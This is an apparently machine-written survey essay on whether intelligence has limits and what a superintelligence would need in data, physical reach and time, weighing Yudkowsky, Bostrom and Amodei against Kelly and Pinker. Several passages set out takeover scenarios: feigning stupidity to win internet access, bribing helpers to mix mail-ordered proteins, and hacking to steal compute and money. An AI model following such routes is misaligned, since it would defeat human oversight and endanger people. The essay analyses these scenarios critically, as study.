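# Whether intelligence has limits, and what a superintelligence would need in data, sensors and physical reach

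## The feats attributed to a superintelligence, and Laplace's demon

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms humans, including large groups of experts, on nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. Researchers, company heads and sceptics disagree sharply about what such a system could do. Much of the disagreement is about a question that predates computers: how much a mind can achieve by thinking alone, and how much also requires measurements, instruments, physical work, materials and time.

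Four feats come up often. One is working out the laws of physics from a few images. In the short story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

The story ends with two more feats, building molecular machines and outwitting an entire civilisation. In it, humans conclude that their universe runs on a computer belonging to a slower, less intelligent alien species. They study the aliens' psychology, pretend to be stupid, and persuade the aliens to give them internet access. They then work out how the aliens' equivalent of proteins fold, send their designs to laboratories that make such molecules, and pay an unsuspecting stranger to mix the vials that arrive by post. The mixture assembles itself into microscopic machines, which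 build better machines. The whole operation takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, makes the claim about real AI. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level ability in all areas, would not stop at human ability or learning speed, and would easily get round human infrastructure and bootstrap itself to overpowering capabilities. In his example, which closely follows the story, the system emails DNA sequences to a firm that ships back proteins, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix them. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a later post with a shorter version of the case, starts from the premise that an AGI able to do science and engineering would probably outperform human intelligence by a wide margin, either immediately or very quickly.

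The heads of two leading AI companies think AI could achieve the fourth feat, curing disease within years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures with AI, believes the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* (2025). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guesses in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could pack the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, with most cancer gone and the human lifespan doubled to 150 years.

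None of these claims is an experimental result. Yudkowsky made his claim about the apple in a piece of fiction, Hassabis was speaking in a television interview, and Amodei warns that his list of cures isn't based on a rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in the details. The useful question is what each feat would require.

### Intelligence and superintelligence

By intelligence, Amodei means a general problem-solving ability that carries over from one domain to another and includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He notes that some researchers deny that such a general ability exists and see only a collection of separate abilities. The Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence, averages an agent's reward over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. Neither definition includes resources such as laboratories, telescopes or money, so intelligence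 in this sense is how well a system uses the resources it has.

The best-known definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes a chess program, however well it plays, because chess is only one domain. The definition doesn't specify how large a margin counts as "greatly".

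In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have since proposed a threshold for superintelligence. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it should finish at least ten times faster. The researchers limit the human team to the technology of 2010 for two reasons. People become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard would keep changing without a fixed date. A team with good enough tools could also build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem, which would make the comparison meaningless. The AI system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

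Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 person-years of work, and by this standard the superintelligence has to do better in about one year.

Amodei bases his medical forecast on "powerful AI", which he defines differently, as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He repeated the definition in a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). A million copies running at 10 times human speed would do ten million person-years of thinking every calendar year. That is fifty times the DeepMind team's total, although hours of thought are a poor measure of results and the two definitions may not describe the same systems. Amodei still expects biology to need five to ten years, so something other than the amount of thinking must be limiting the pace.

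### What Laplace imagined

The extreme case is a mind with all the information and thinking power it needs. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace supposes an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces of nature and the situation of everything in it, and that is "sufficiently vast to submit these data to analysis". For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

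Laplace was explaining probability, not forecasting a machine. The book grew out of a 1795 lecture on the subject, and the demon appears in the chapter on what probability is. Laplace held that every event, even the path of a single molecule of air, follows from earlier causes as strictly as the planets' orbits do. On that view, "chance" is only a word for people's ignorance of the true causes, and a probability depends partly on what somebody knows and partly on what they don't. The demon knows everything, so it would have no use for probabilities.

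His own example is a set of three urns, A, B and C. One holds only black balls and the other two hold only white ones. A person who knows nothing more should put the probability of drawing a black ball from C at one third. The probability rises to one half if they learn that A holds white balls, and to certainty if they then learn that B does too, although the balls in C stay the same throughout.

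Each step in Laplace's urn example depends on a new piece of information, and a superintelligence without it would be stuck at one third like everybody else. In real problems, though, scattered evidence often contains an answer that a better reasoner could extract. In his apple example, Yudkowsky makes a claim about how much such a reasoner could extract.

Laplace also offered astronomy as a feeble human version of the demon. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one comet, and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then laboriously calculated by hand how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. It did so within about a month of that date.

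Clairaut needed a law of gravity, a record of past sightings and a great deal of arithmetic. The demon has all three without limit:

- complete laws, so that it knows every force that acts;
- complete data, meaning the state of everything at one instant;
- unlimited calculation, so that it can work out any consequence of the other two.

More intelligence helps most directly with calculation, at least if it includes better methods or faster thought. It also helps with discovering laws, since that depends partly on thinking of them. But a system cannot learn where the atoms are through intelligence alone. Chaos and quantum physics both bear on whether even complete knowledge of the present would let the demon predict the future.

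Laplace's picture still shapes what people expect of AI. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, lists it among the reasons for believing that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited. If the world is as predictable as Laplace suggests, the reasoning goes, a sufficiently intelligent agent could exploit that regularity and excel at anything. Heninger and Johnson dispute that the world is so predictable. Even if it were, the reasoning would have a gap, because Laplace's demon can only predict. Laplace didn't give it hands, tools, money or people to carry out its orders. Clairaut, similarly, could predict when the comet would return but had no means of changing its course.

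### From data to action

A feat in the world therefore needs more than the demon has. The system must get data from sensors or from records that people have made, think about the data, and then act on its conclusions through its physical reach, which covers machines, laboratories, robots, networks and people acting on its behalf. All of this takes time, only some of which depends on the computer's speed. The system usually has to repeat these steps, because the outcome of one action is the data for the next attempt.

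The four feats lean on different parts of it.

| Feat | Data in | Thought | Action out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics from a few images | Some video frames | Generating and ranking possible laws | None | Computing time |
| Molecular machines | How molecules fold, bind and react | Designing parts that assemble themselves | Synthesis, mixing, later production | Chemical reactions, failed attempts |
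| Curing disease | Measurements of cells, animals and patients | Finding causes, designing treatments | Experiments, trials, manufacture, delivery | Months or more for animal experiments, often years for human ones, by Amodei's account |
| Outwitting humanity | Knowledge of people, institutions and networks | Planning, persuasion, concealment | Messages, money, machines, helpers | The pace at which people act and respond |

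Inferring physics from a few frames of video is similar to what Laplace's demon does, but without most of the demon's data. The result is a hypothesis, so the superintelligence doesn't have to build anything, and the dispute is only about how much information the frames contain.

Building molecular machines takes more than intelligence, and Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* is more careful about this than its reputation suggests. Before the humans build anything, they read the aliens' physics papers and learn from experiments the aliens had run. They use alien laboratories, stolen computing resources and a stranger who does the manual work. Only once the machines exist can they, in the narrator's words, "begin to do things at a reasonable speed". A sceptic can point out that the plot depends on this borrowed equipment, and Yudkowsky can answer that it was easy to borrow. A superintelligence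 needs data and physical reach, but it doesn't have to own the sources of either at the start.

The most striking claims about disease so far concern drug discovery. Hassabis told CBS News that AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he believes moving drug discovery from the laboratory bench into computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient". He is applying this idea at Isomorphic Labs, a Google spinoff. According to the same article, its cancer drugs were in preclinical trials, which come before any tests in humans, and the company hoped to start clinical trials by the end of the year. Even if the thousandfold figure is right, it applies only to discovery, and the resulting candidates still have to be tested in living bodies.

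### Four questions in one

The question "How powerful would a superintelligence be?" contains at least four separate questions, and people often present an answer to one as an answer to another.

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems. They add that exceeding human intelligence by a large margin would not make a system omniscient or omnipotent.

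Whether or not minds have limits, a task can have a ceiling, which is the best performance any mind could reach on it. The headroom is the distance between that ceiling and the best human performance. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* (2016) allows for ceilings by requiring a superintelligence to be either far better than all humans in a cognitive domain or optimal there. At tic-tac-toe, as a matter of pure logic, it would play perfectly and still fail to beat a competent person. Heninger and Johnson point out that headroom can be small either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence would do it badly. Equal scores for humans and machines would not distinguish between these cases.

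The returns to intelligence are how much more gets done when intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed. Even if a task has enormous room for improvement, a smarter mind may do little better at it without better instruments. Amodei thinks people should get used to asking "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

The end of his sentence is a separate question. Even when a result is possible and intelligence is what it needs, the result can still take years. In his own forecast about ageing, Amodei concedes that researchers might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without anybody knowing it yet, since the people affected would not have had time to grow old.

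The possibility of minds far above ours does not show that one of them would cure ageing by a given date, and the known limits on computation and physics do not show that it couldn't. Genewein and colleagues list many such limits, including the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, the finite precision of measurements and the problems that no computer can solve. They conclude that these limits do not easily settle whether concrete feats such as "curing" ageing are possible.

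There are three main positions on these questions. Yudkowsky and others hold that there is vast room above human intelligence, and that a mind far enough above it would obtain data, physical reach and power on its own. Critics reject the idea of "unlimited intelligence" because they think intelligence is not a single quantity that could be increased without limit. A third group, including Amodei, expects more intelligence to achieve a great deal until another input, such as data, time, materials or permission, becomes a bottleneck that limits how fast results can come.

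## The case that intelligence has vast room to grow and turns into power

The claim that minds could far surpass human ones rests on different evidence from the claim that such a mind would gain power, and someone could accept one without the other.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the classic argument that intelligence has vast room to grow in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He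 opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

Good compares the machine with one clever person, but large teams design computers. A machine slightly better than the best engineer couldn't replace a chip manufacturer unless somebody ran many copies of it. The argument also works only if each machine improves on the last by enough to keep the process going. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky considers this the key issue and calls it returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. If every round of improvement brought half the gain of the round before, the total gain would never reach twice the first, and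 there would be no explosion.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala recounts Yudkowsky's argument from evolution. The human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet humans can do vastly more. Equal gains in ability therefore don't always require multiplying the hardware. Natural selection can change brain size quickly, so if a bigger brain had been enough, the path from chimpanzees to humans would probably have been much shorter. Yudkowsky concludes that brains also needed better algorithms. This evidence comes from a single transition, and it doesn't show that the next one would require as little extra hardware.

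### Why brains beat claws

The best-known argument that intelligence turns into power is Yudkowsky's essay *The Power of Intelligence*, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit he co-founded. It begins with animals fighting for hundreds of millions of years with teeth, claws, shells and venom. Every weapon led to a defence and every species kept to its niche, so an observer would have had no reason to expect an ultimate weapon. Then humans evolved, with soft bodies and no armour, claws or venom, and eventually built nuclear bombs.

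Yudkowsky argues that intelligence is useful for far more than books and exams. Some people object that intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees", or ask where an AI would get money. He answers that people invented both guns and money. His model of intelligence is an ordinary human being, who would die in a vacuum, yet humans have left footprints on the moon.

This is a good argument against the view that intelligence and power are unrelated. It is a weaker guide to what one new mind could do, because people with much the same brains as ours lived for tens of thousands of years without guns or money. To develop them, people also needed hands, language, large populations and knowledge built up over generations. Supporters of the argument can accept all this and reply that an AI would start with that knowledge, in a world that already has guns and banks.

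### Three forms and six superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass a human one. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than a person. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing system of minds. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Speed is the easiest form to imagine. Bostrom estimates that a mind running a million times faster than a brain could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. To explain quality, he points to animals that cannot reach human ability however intensively people train them. Sotala says these animals have the same opportunities to observe as humans but lack the ability to use what they observe. Extra time would not help them. Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology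 to create the other two, so it may not matter much which comes first.

Bostrom reasons about power in a similar way. He lists six "superpowers", each a task at which a system could far exceed people: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money. A system that started with one could use it to get others. For example, a skilled hacker could steal computing power and money, then use the money to buy hardware and influence. Improving its own intelligence is the most useful of the six, since the system could use it to become good at the other five. His argument therefore doesn't require an AI to be good at everything from the start. The process could still stall if one ability did little to help the system gain the next, for example if stolen computing power brought little extra intelligence, or if the owners noticed the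 theft.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, is the most prominent recent version of the case for general readers. Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it, and argue that humans dominate the planet because they can do both in almost any area. Transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, and developers can copy a trained AI or make it larger, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect machines to surpass people at both. They don't claim to know how a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. They compare the situation to chess, where a weak player can't foresee a much stronger opponent's moves but can still expect to lose.

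The book's title also depends on the argument that developers using anything like today's methods could not reliably control such a system's goals. Someone who rejected that argument could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about the power of superintelligence and still expect it to cure diseases, as Amodei does.

### The argument for headroom

All of these writers need there to be a lot of room above human intelligence. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

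1. Human brains face limits that have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be.
2. Natural selection produced a brain good enough to start a technological civilisation, and has had little time to improve it since.
3. Machines escape most of these limits, because people can enlarge them, speed them up, copy them and link them together.
4. Machines can therefore become far more intelligent than people.

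Sotala supports the first premise by describing biological limits on the human brain. The birth canal limits the size of the skull, and the brain's energy use limits the number of cells. Signals travel slowly along neurons. As a brain grows, wiring takes up an increasing share of its volume and leaves less for computation. The ion channels that produce nerve signals are somewhat unreliable. None of these limits marks a point at which more intelligence would stop being useful.

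Bostrom defends the second premise by suggesting that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation, since they were the first to start one. The timing makes this plausible, because agriculture is only about ten thousand years old and technology has changed far faster than brains evolve.

For the third, Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. The last column of the table shows which form of superintelligence each advantage would most directly support.

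| Advantage | What it allows | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Today's language models can take in several books in seconds | Speed |
| Internal processing speed | More computing power can make a chain of thought faster or run many at once | Speed |
| Working memory and memorisation | Systems already memorise large parts of the internet, and their working memory can be far larger than a person's | Quality |
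| Independence from hardware | A system can move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while it is running | Speed |
| Exact copying | People can copy a system's code and everything it has learned, then pause, restore or multiply it | Collective |
| Sharing of experience | Copies can exchange recordings of what they did, and similar copies can pool what they learn directly | Collective |

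Copying is the advantage that humans come least close to matching. Every new doctor needs years of training, whereas developers would have to train a digital doctor only once. Genewein and colleagues also estimate how many copies there could be. Computing power per dollar has been growing about 1.5 times a year and spending on hardware about 2.5 times, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, these increase "effective compute", the amount of useful computation available, roughly tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would bring a ten-billionfold increase, so for every copy of an AI that people can run today, they could then run more copies than there are human beings.

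The researchers stress that each of these growth rates is uncertain. More copies also don't necessarily mean smarter ones. They note that if returns diminish steeply, each further step in capability could require multiplying effective compute, and progress would be slow.

Digital systems also have disadvantages. Analogue computation, which works with continuous signals as brains partly do, could use less energy. Digital systems have to convert between analogue and digital signals whenever they measure or move anything in the physical world. A copy that studies a recording of another copy's decisions may learn less than it would by acting itself, because watching doesn't always reveal what caused what. Genewein and colleagues also discuss the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence's worry that machines might never learn to form abstractions. He argues that people have to compress the world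 into abstractions because they communicate so slowly, and that a machine with a fast connection has less need to. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give models at least some human abstractions, though it isn't clear whether this is enough.

### What human experts can do

Sotala uses research on human experts to explore what better thinking would consist of, beyond faster hardware and more copies. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as few observations as possible, which actions will best achieve a goal. Experts do this by building mental representations, which are stored patterns they use to recognize what matters in a situation and predict what will happen next.

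One of his examples comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant and his crew were spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for a small fire, and the fire was too quiet for one that hot. The lieutenant ordered everybody out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed moments later. The fire was in a basement he hadn't known existed. He first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, but he had noticed that the scene didn't match the pattern of a kitchen fire.

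When no stored pattern fits, experts mentally simulate what might happen. Klein found that these simulations tend to involve only about three causes and six steps, and he suspects that working memory is the reason. Computer models already handle thousands or tens of thousands of variables, though Sotala doesn't claim that this makes them good forecasters. Combining many different kinds of model into one flexible simulation would probably take far more memory and computing power than the models of his day used.

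#### Forecasting

His best evidence that better simulation is useful comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Volunteers gave probabilities for political events, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. Tetlock scored them on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.5. After the first year the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25, and the others scored 0.37. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away.

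Critics such as Lawrence argue that uncertainty builds up so quickly that looking further ahead takes exponentially more computation. The tournament is some evidence against a simple version of this view. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so Sotala thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the other participants, yet they could forecast about three times as far ahead. Working in teams improved forecasts by a further 0.05 to 0.10 points in the first year, although each member had to read much of the same material and could share it only as fast as people write and read. An AI could split a question into parts, send a copy of itself to investigate each one and combine the results.

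Superforecasters also reportedly did about 30 percent better than intelligence analysts who had access to secret data. The claim comes from an unnamed participant in the project, cited in a newspaper column, and the intelligence agencies have neither confirmed nor denied it.

The tournament shows that most people fall well short of what a person can do with public information. But all of its forecasters were human, so we can't tell from it how much better the best possible forecaster would be than a superforecaster.

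#### Patterns and learning

Pattern recognition could matter more than simulation because it can change which subjects are predictable. Experts develop reliable intuition only where stable cues exist and feedback comes quickly. Weather forecasters and chess masters have both, whereas stockbrokers and parole officers mostly don't. But some observers can find cues that others miss. Weather forecasting was largely guesswork until meteorologists could use theory to decide what to measure. Researchers have found that software using people's Facebook "likes" can judge their personalities slightly better than their friends can. A more capable system might find cues in other subjects that now look unpredictable, if they exist.

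Sotala also asks whether more intelligence still helps at the top of the human range. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented Americans for decades. Even within the top 1 percent of ability, people in the highest quarter did better than those in the lowest.

| Group | Doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|
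| General population | about 1% | – | 1% |
| Top 1%, lowest quarter | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Top 1%, highest quarter | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | – | – | 19% |

These figures show no sign that returns to intelligence vanish within the human range. But they are correlations, and the tenure figures partly measure who wins a fixed number of jobs, which wouldn't change if everybody were a little cleverer. Patents are better evidence because their number isn't fixed, but a patent is weak evidence of how much an invention is worth.

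Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits, but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. He thinks no system could make a plan that foresaw every contingency, but it could respond to each new situation better than its opponents, as good players do in most games. In the 2016 draft, before peer review, he considered it plausible that AI systems could become major or even dominant actors within "days or weeks". In the revised version, he says only that AI might gain significant real-world capabilities in a relatively brief time, and that nobody can rule this out.

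### How far above us is the maximum?

The headroom argument makes a strong case that humans are not the most intelligent minds possible, but a much weaker one that the best possible performance is far above ours on every task that matters.

The argument is about minds in general, but each task has its own limit on how well any mind can do it. Long-term political forecasting is the clearest example in Sotala's own evidence. Accuracy falls towards chance for events three to five years away, and Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two leading researchers on expertise, think such forecasts have practically no valid cues to draw on. If they are right, an AI free of the human brain's physical limits would forecast these events no better. An AI might discover cues that people have missed, as meteorologists did, but somebody has to show this for each subject.

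The argument doesn't establish how far above the human level intelligence could go, either. Sotala expects sharply diminishing returns to intelligence at some point and admits that nobody knows whether that point is near the human level. He sees no obvious reason why it should coincide with the limits of human biology. That is a good reason to doubt that it lies exactly at our level, but it could be a little above us or far above. He also allows that returns may have been diminishing all along, even while extra intelligence still gave a net evolutionary advantage.

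The two may not be entirely independent, because natural selection stops enlarging a brain once the drawbacks of extra tissue outweigh its benefits for survival and reproduction. Human brains may have stopped growing because extra intelligence no longer helped much. But its value to hunter-gatherers could be quite different from its value for designing drugs or computer chips, so the size of our brains is poor evidence in either direction.

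Supporters reply that an AI wouldn't need to excel at every task. Bostrom thinks a large lead in a few areas would be enough if the AI could use it to gain a lead in the others. Sotala suggests that software security and mathematics could be such areas, since an AI could master them largely from existing material, while physics would probably need new experiments. Later results support him on both subjects. Genewein and colleagues cite OpenAI's reports of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with machine-checkable proofs, and of nearly a thousand security flaws that AI found in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Neither result shows that an AI could use skill at mathematics or hacking to obtain a working laboratory or an army, which is the step in Bostrom's argument with the least evidence.

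Their other reply is that a superintelligence would only have to beat people, not come near any ceiling, just as a chess player who is far from perfect can beat a beginner every time. This is a fair point, and it means that limits on prediction don't protect anybody from a better predictor. But chess gives both sides the same pieces, and millions of games have shown how much a difference in skill matters. Nobody has such a record for a contest between an AI and a civilisation, and the civilisation would start with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations. A grandmaster can beat a beginner without a queen, but not with only a king. How much a superintelligence could do with its lead would depend partly on what it controlled at the start and how quickly it could get more.

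## The case that unlimited intelligence is a mistaken idea

Chess ratings show how far a grandmaster is above a beginner. When Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe minds far above ours, they assume that people can compare general intelligence in roughly the same way. Some critics deny that any such comparison is possible. Others are willing to imagine a machine that out-thinks everybody, but deny that thinking alone would give it much knowledge or power.

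### One quantity or many?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, attacked the idea of unlimited intelligence in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a well-known 2017 essay on his blog, The Technium. If intelligence were one quantity, he argues, zoologists should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus from least to most intelligent, but they have no scientific way to do it. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is much worse than we are at most other things. Kelly concludes that there are many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, and that "smarter than humans" therefore means nothing.

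Kelly compares intelligence with physical strength. After 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut any human being, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expects the same of AI, because every design involves trade-offs and a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) have since made a more careful version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and a system can be excellent in some and hopeless in others. To give a system a single score, someone has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. No list or set of weights is uniquely correct, so one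 method might score a system at 3.56 while an equally reasonable method gives a very different number.

A single score would still be useful if different abilities always rose and fell together. IQ scores may work a little like this in humans, but language models can beat the average person on an IQ test without having the other abilities that usually come with a high score in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few humans would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't think such a mistake proves that a system is stupid, just as falling for an optical illusion doesn't prove that a person is. By the same reasoning, one brilliant result doesn't show that a system is brilliant at anything else.

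The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies to Kelly in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a machine could exceed people in every relevant dimension of intelligence, and would then be smarter even by Kelly's standards. This also addresses the problem of weights. If one system is better than another at every task on the list, it scores higher under any weights, as long as none is negative and at least one is above zero. The choice of weights can change which system scores higher only when each is better at something.

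Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this case, because AI systems are designed so differently from us that they think the systems will keep some weaknesses where people do better. Russell also replies that a machine wouldn't need to outperform people at everything. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but humans still decide what happens to chimpanzees.

Kelly's argument therefore works against a general ranking of minds, but not against the fear of a machine that is ahead in hacking, persuasion, strategy and science. It does give a reason to ask what such a machine would be bad at. A system that plans very well but misjudges whether its helpers will keep a secret could fail because of that one weakness, which nobody could detect from its average score.

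### Finite limits can still be far away

Kelly also finds no evidence that intelligence can increase forever. He writes that every other physical quantity, including temperature, space and time, is finite as far as science knows, so intelligence probably is too. He asks why the limit couldn't be at the human level or just above it.

Physicists don't know whether space is finite, but a bigger problem with the argument is that the main supporters of superintelligence don't claim that intelligence is infinite. Sotala, and Genewein and colleagues, all accept that it has limits. Yudkowsky answers arguments of this kind by saying that a supernova isn't infinitely hot either, but a fireproof suit won't save anybody standing next to one. To reassure people, Kelly would have to show that the limit is close, but he only asks why it couldn't be.

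Kelly's evidence about the pace of progress is more interesting. He asked the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects human-level AI by 2029, for proof that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that each additional level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so exponential effort produces linear progress. Genewein and colleagues raise the same worry about diminishing returns, and the philosopher David Thorstad has developed it much further.

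### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

The psychologist Steven Pinker agrees with Kelly that general intelligence is a meaningless concept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published Pinker's essay with his own reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker argues that whether a strategy is intelligent depends on the goal and the environment. For example, a clever strategy for winning a basketball game would be stupid for a team trying to lose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expects engineers to build "better and better gadgets" rather than one algorithm that can do anything.

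Aaronson admits he can't define general intelligence or superintelligence, and offers an example instead. If thinking is a form of computation, a computer could in principle simulate Albert Einstein's brain, neuron by neuron, and run it a thousand times faster. Given everything the real Einstein knew about physics in 1904, the simulation would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then adds sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, each able to work with thousands of copies of itself. He says most people would call this superintelligence, so whether anybody can build it is an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

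Pinker replies that Einstein was not brilliant at everything. In the early 1950s Einstein believed that only a world government could prevent humanity from destroying itself, and a faster Einstein would have given the same advice sooner. This argument is fair for one genius but weaker for a large group with different talents.

Pinker also doubts that speed helps much with a search that grows exponentially. Suppose that every extra bit in the description of a theory doubles the number of possible theories. A mind that checks theories a thousand times faster could then search descriptions only about ten bits longer, because ten doublings make 1,024. Aaronson says this changes the subject, because the simulated Einstein would already have the real one's talent for skipping nearly all the wrong theories, and the computer would then speed him up. Aaronson is right, because Pinker's calculation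 applies to blind search and Einstein didn't search blindly.

Pinker's best reply is that faster thinking wouldn't speed up the particle accelerators and clinical trials that produce data, so scientists who thought a thousand times faster wouldn't make progress a thousand times faster. Aaronson had already accepted that his simulated Einstein would have to wait for human physicists to run experiments. At a thousand times normal speed, a one-month experiment would feel like an 83-year wait. Einstein is also a convenient example because most of the observations he needed existed by 1904, whereas a simulated cancer researcher would spend much more time waiting for new data.

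The two men returned to the subject a month later. The writer Sarah Constantin had pointed out that Pinker defends the validity of *g*, the statistical factor behind people's tendency to do well on one kind of mental test if they do well on others. She asked why it wouldn't make sense to imagine much more *g* than any human has. Pinker answered that *g* is like an overall score in the pentathlon. Better swimmers may also be better fencers on average, but the score doesn't explain how bodies work, and nobody could build a super-athlete by extrapolating it. He compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which people could recognise but will never encounter.

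In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson took this as a change of position. By "coherent" he means that people could recognise the thing if they saw it. A perpetual motion machine is coherent in this sense, although physics rules it out, but a square circle isn't. If superintelligence is like Superman, the idea is coherent and the only question is whether it can exist. Aaronson sees nothing in physics or logic to prevent it. He imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why anybody would expect one device to play music, deliver messages, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations. The sceptic would have been right that such a device was difficult to build, but computers now do all of these things.

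Pinker's own example was the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people predicted in the 1960s. Such machines are physically possible, but they would be very hard to build and hardly worth having. This is a better objection than the charge of incoherence, because plenty of possible machines never get built. But it depends on a judgement about cost and demand, and companies are now spending heavily on general-purpose AI.

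### Thinkism

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. His main example is ageing. Nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain enough data. Researchers need new experiments, which give contradictory results that lead to more experiments. Each experiment on living cells takes days, months or years, and no amount of intelligence speeds up a cell's metabolism. In physics, people a thousand times smarter than today's physicists would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

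Kelly argues that running the experiments on a computer would save time only if the simulation left something out. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. Researchers also have to check any simplified model against reality, and those checks run at real-world speed.

Pinker makes much the same argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he says that people who fear superintelligence confuse it with Laplace's demon. A real system has to learn about objects and people by dealing with them, one domain at a time, while events unfold at their own pace. It has to propose explanations and test them, and running an algorithm faster can't replace that work. Reading the whole internet wouldn't make it omniscient, because the data there is finite.

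Pinker is right that no AI will have the demon's data. But "one domain at a time" describes a single learner. Thousands of copies could study thousands of domains at once and share what they learned, even if every experiment took as long as before. A simplified model can also be good enough, as Clairaut's was, although it ignored nearly everything about Halley's comet except its motion and the gravitational pull on it.

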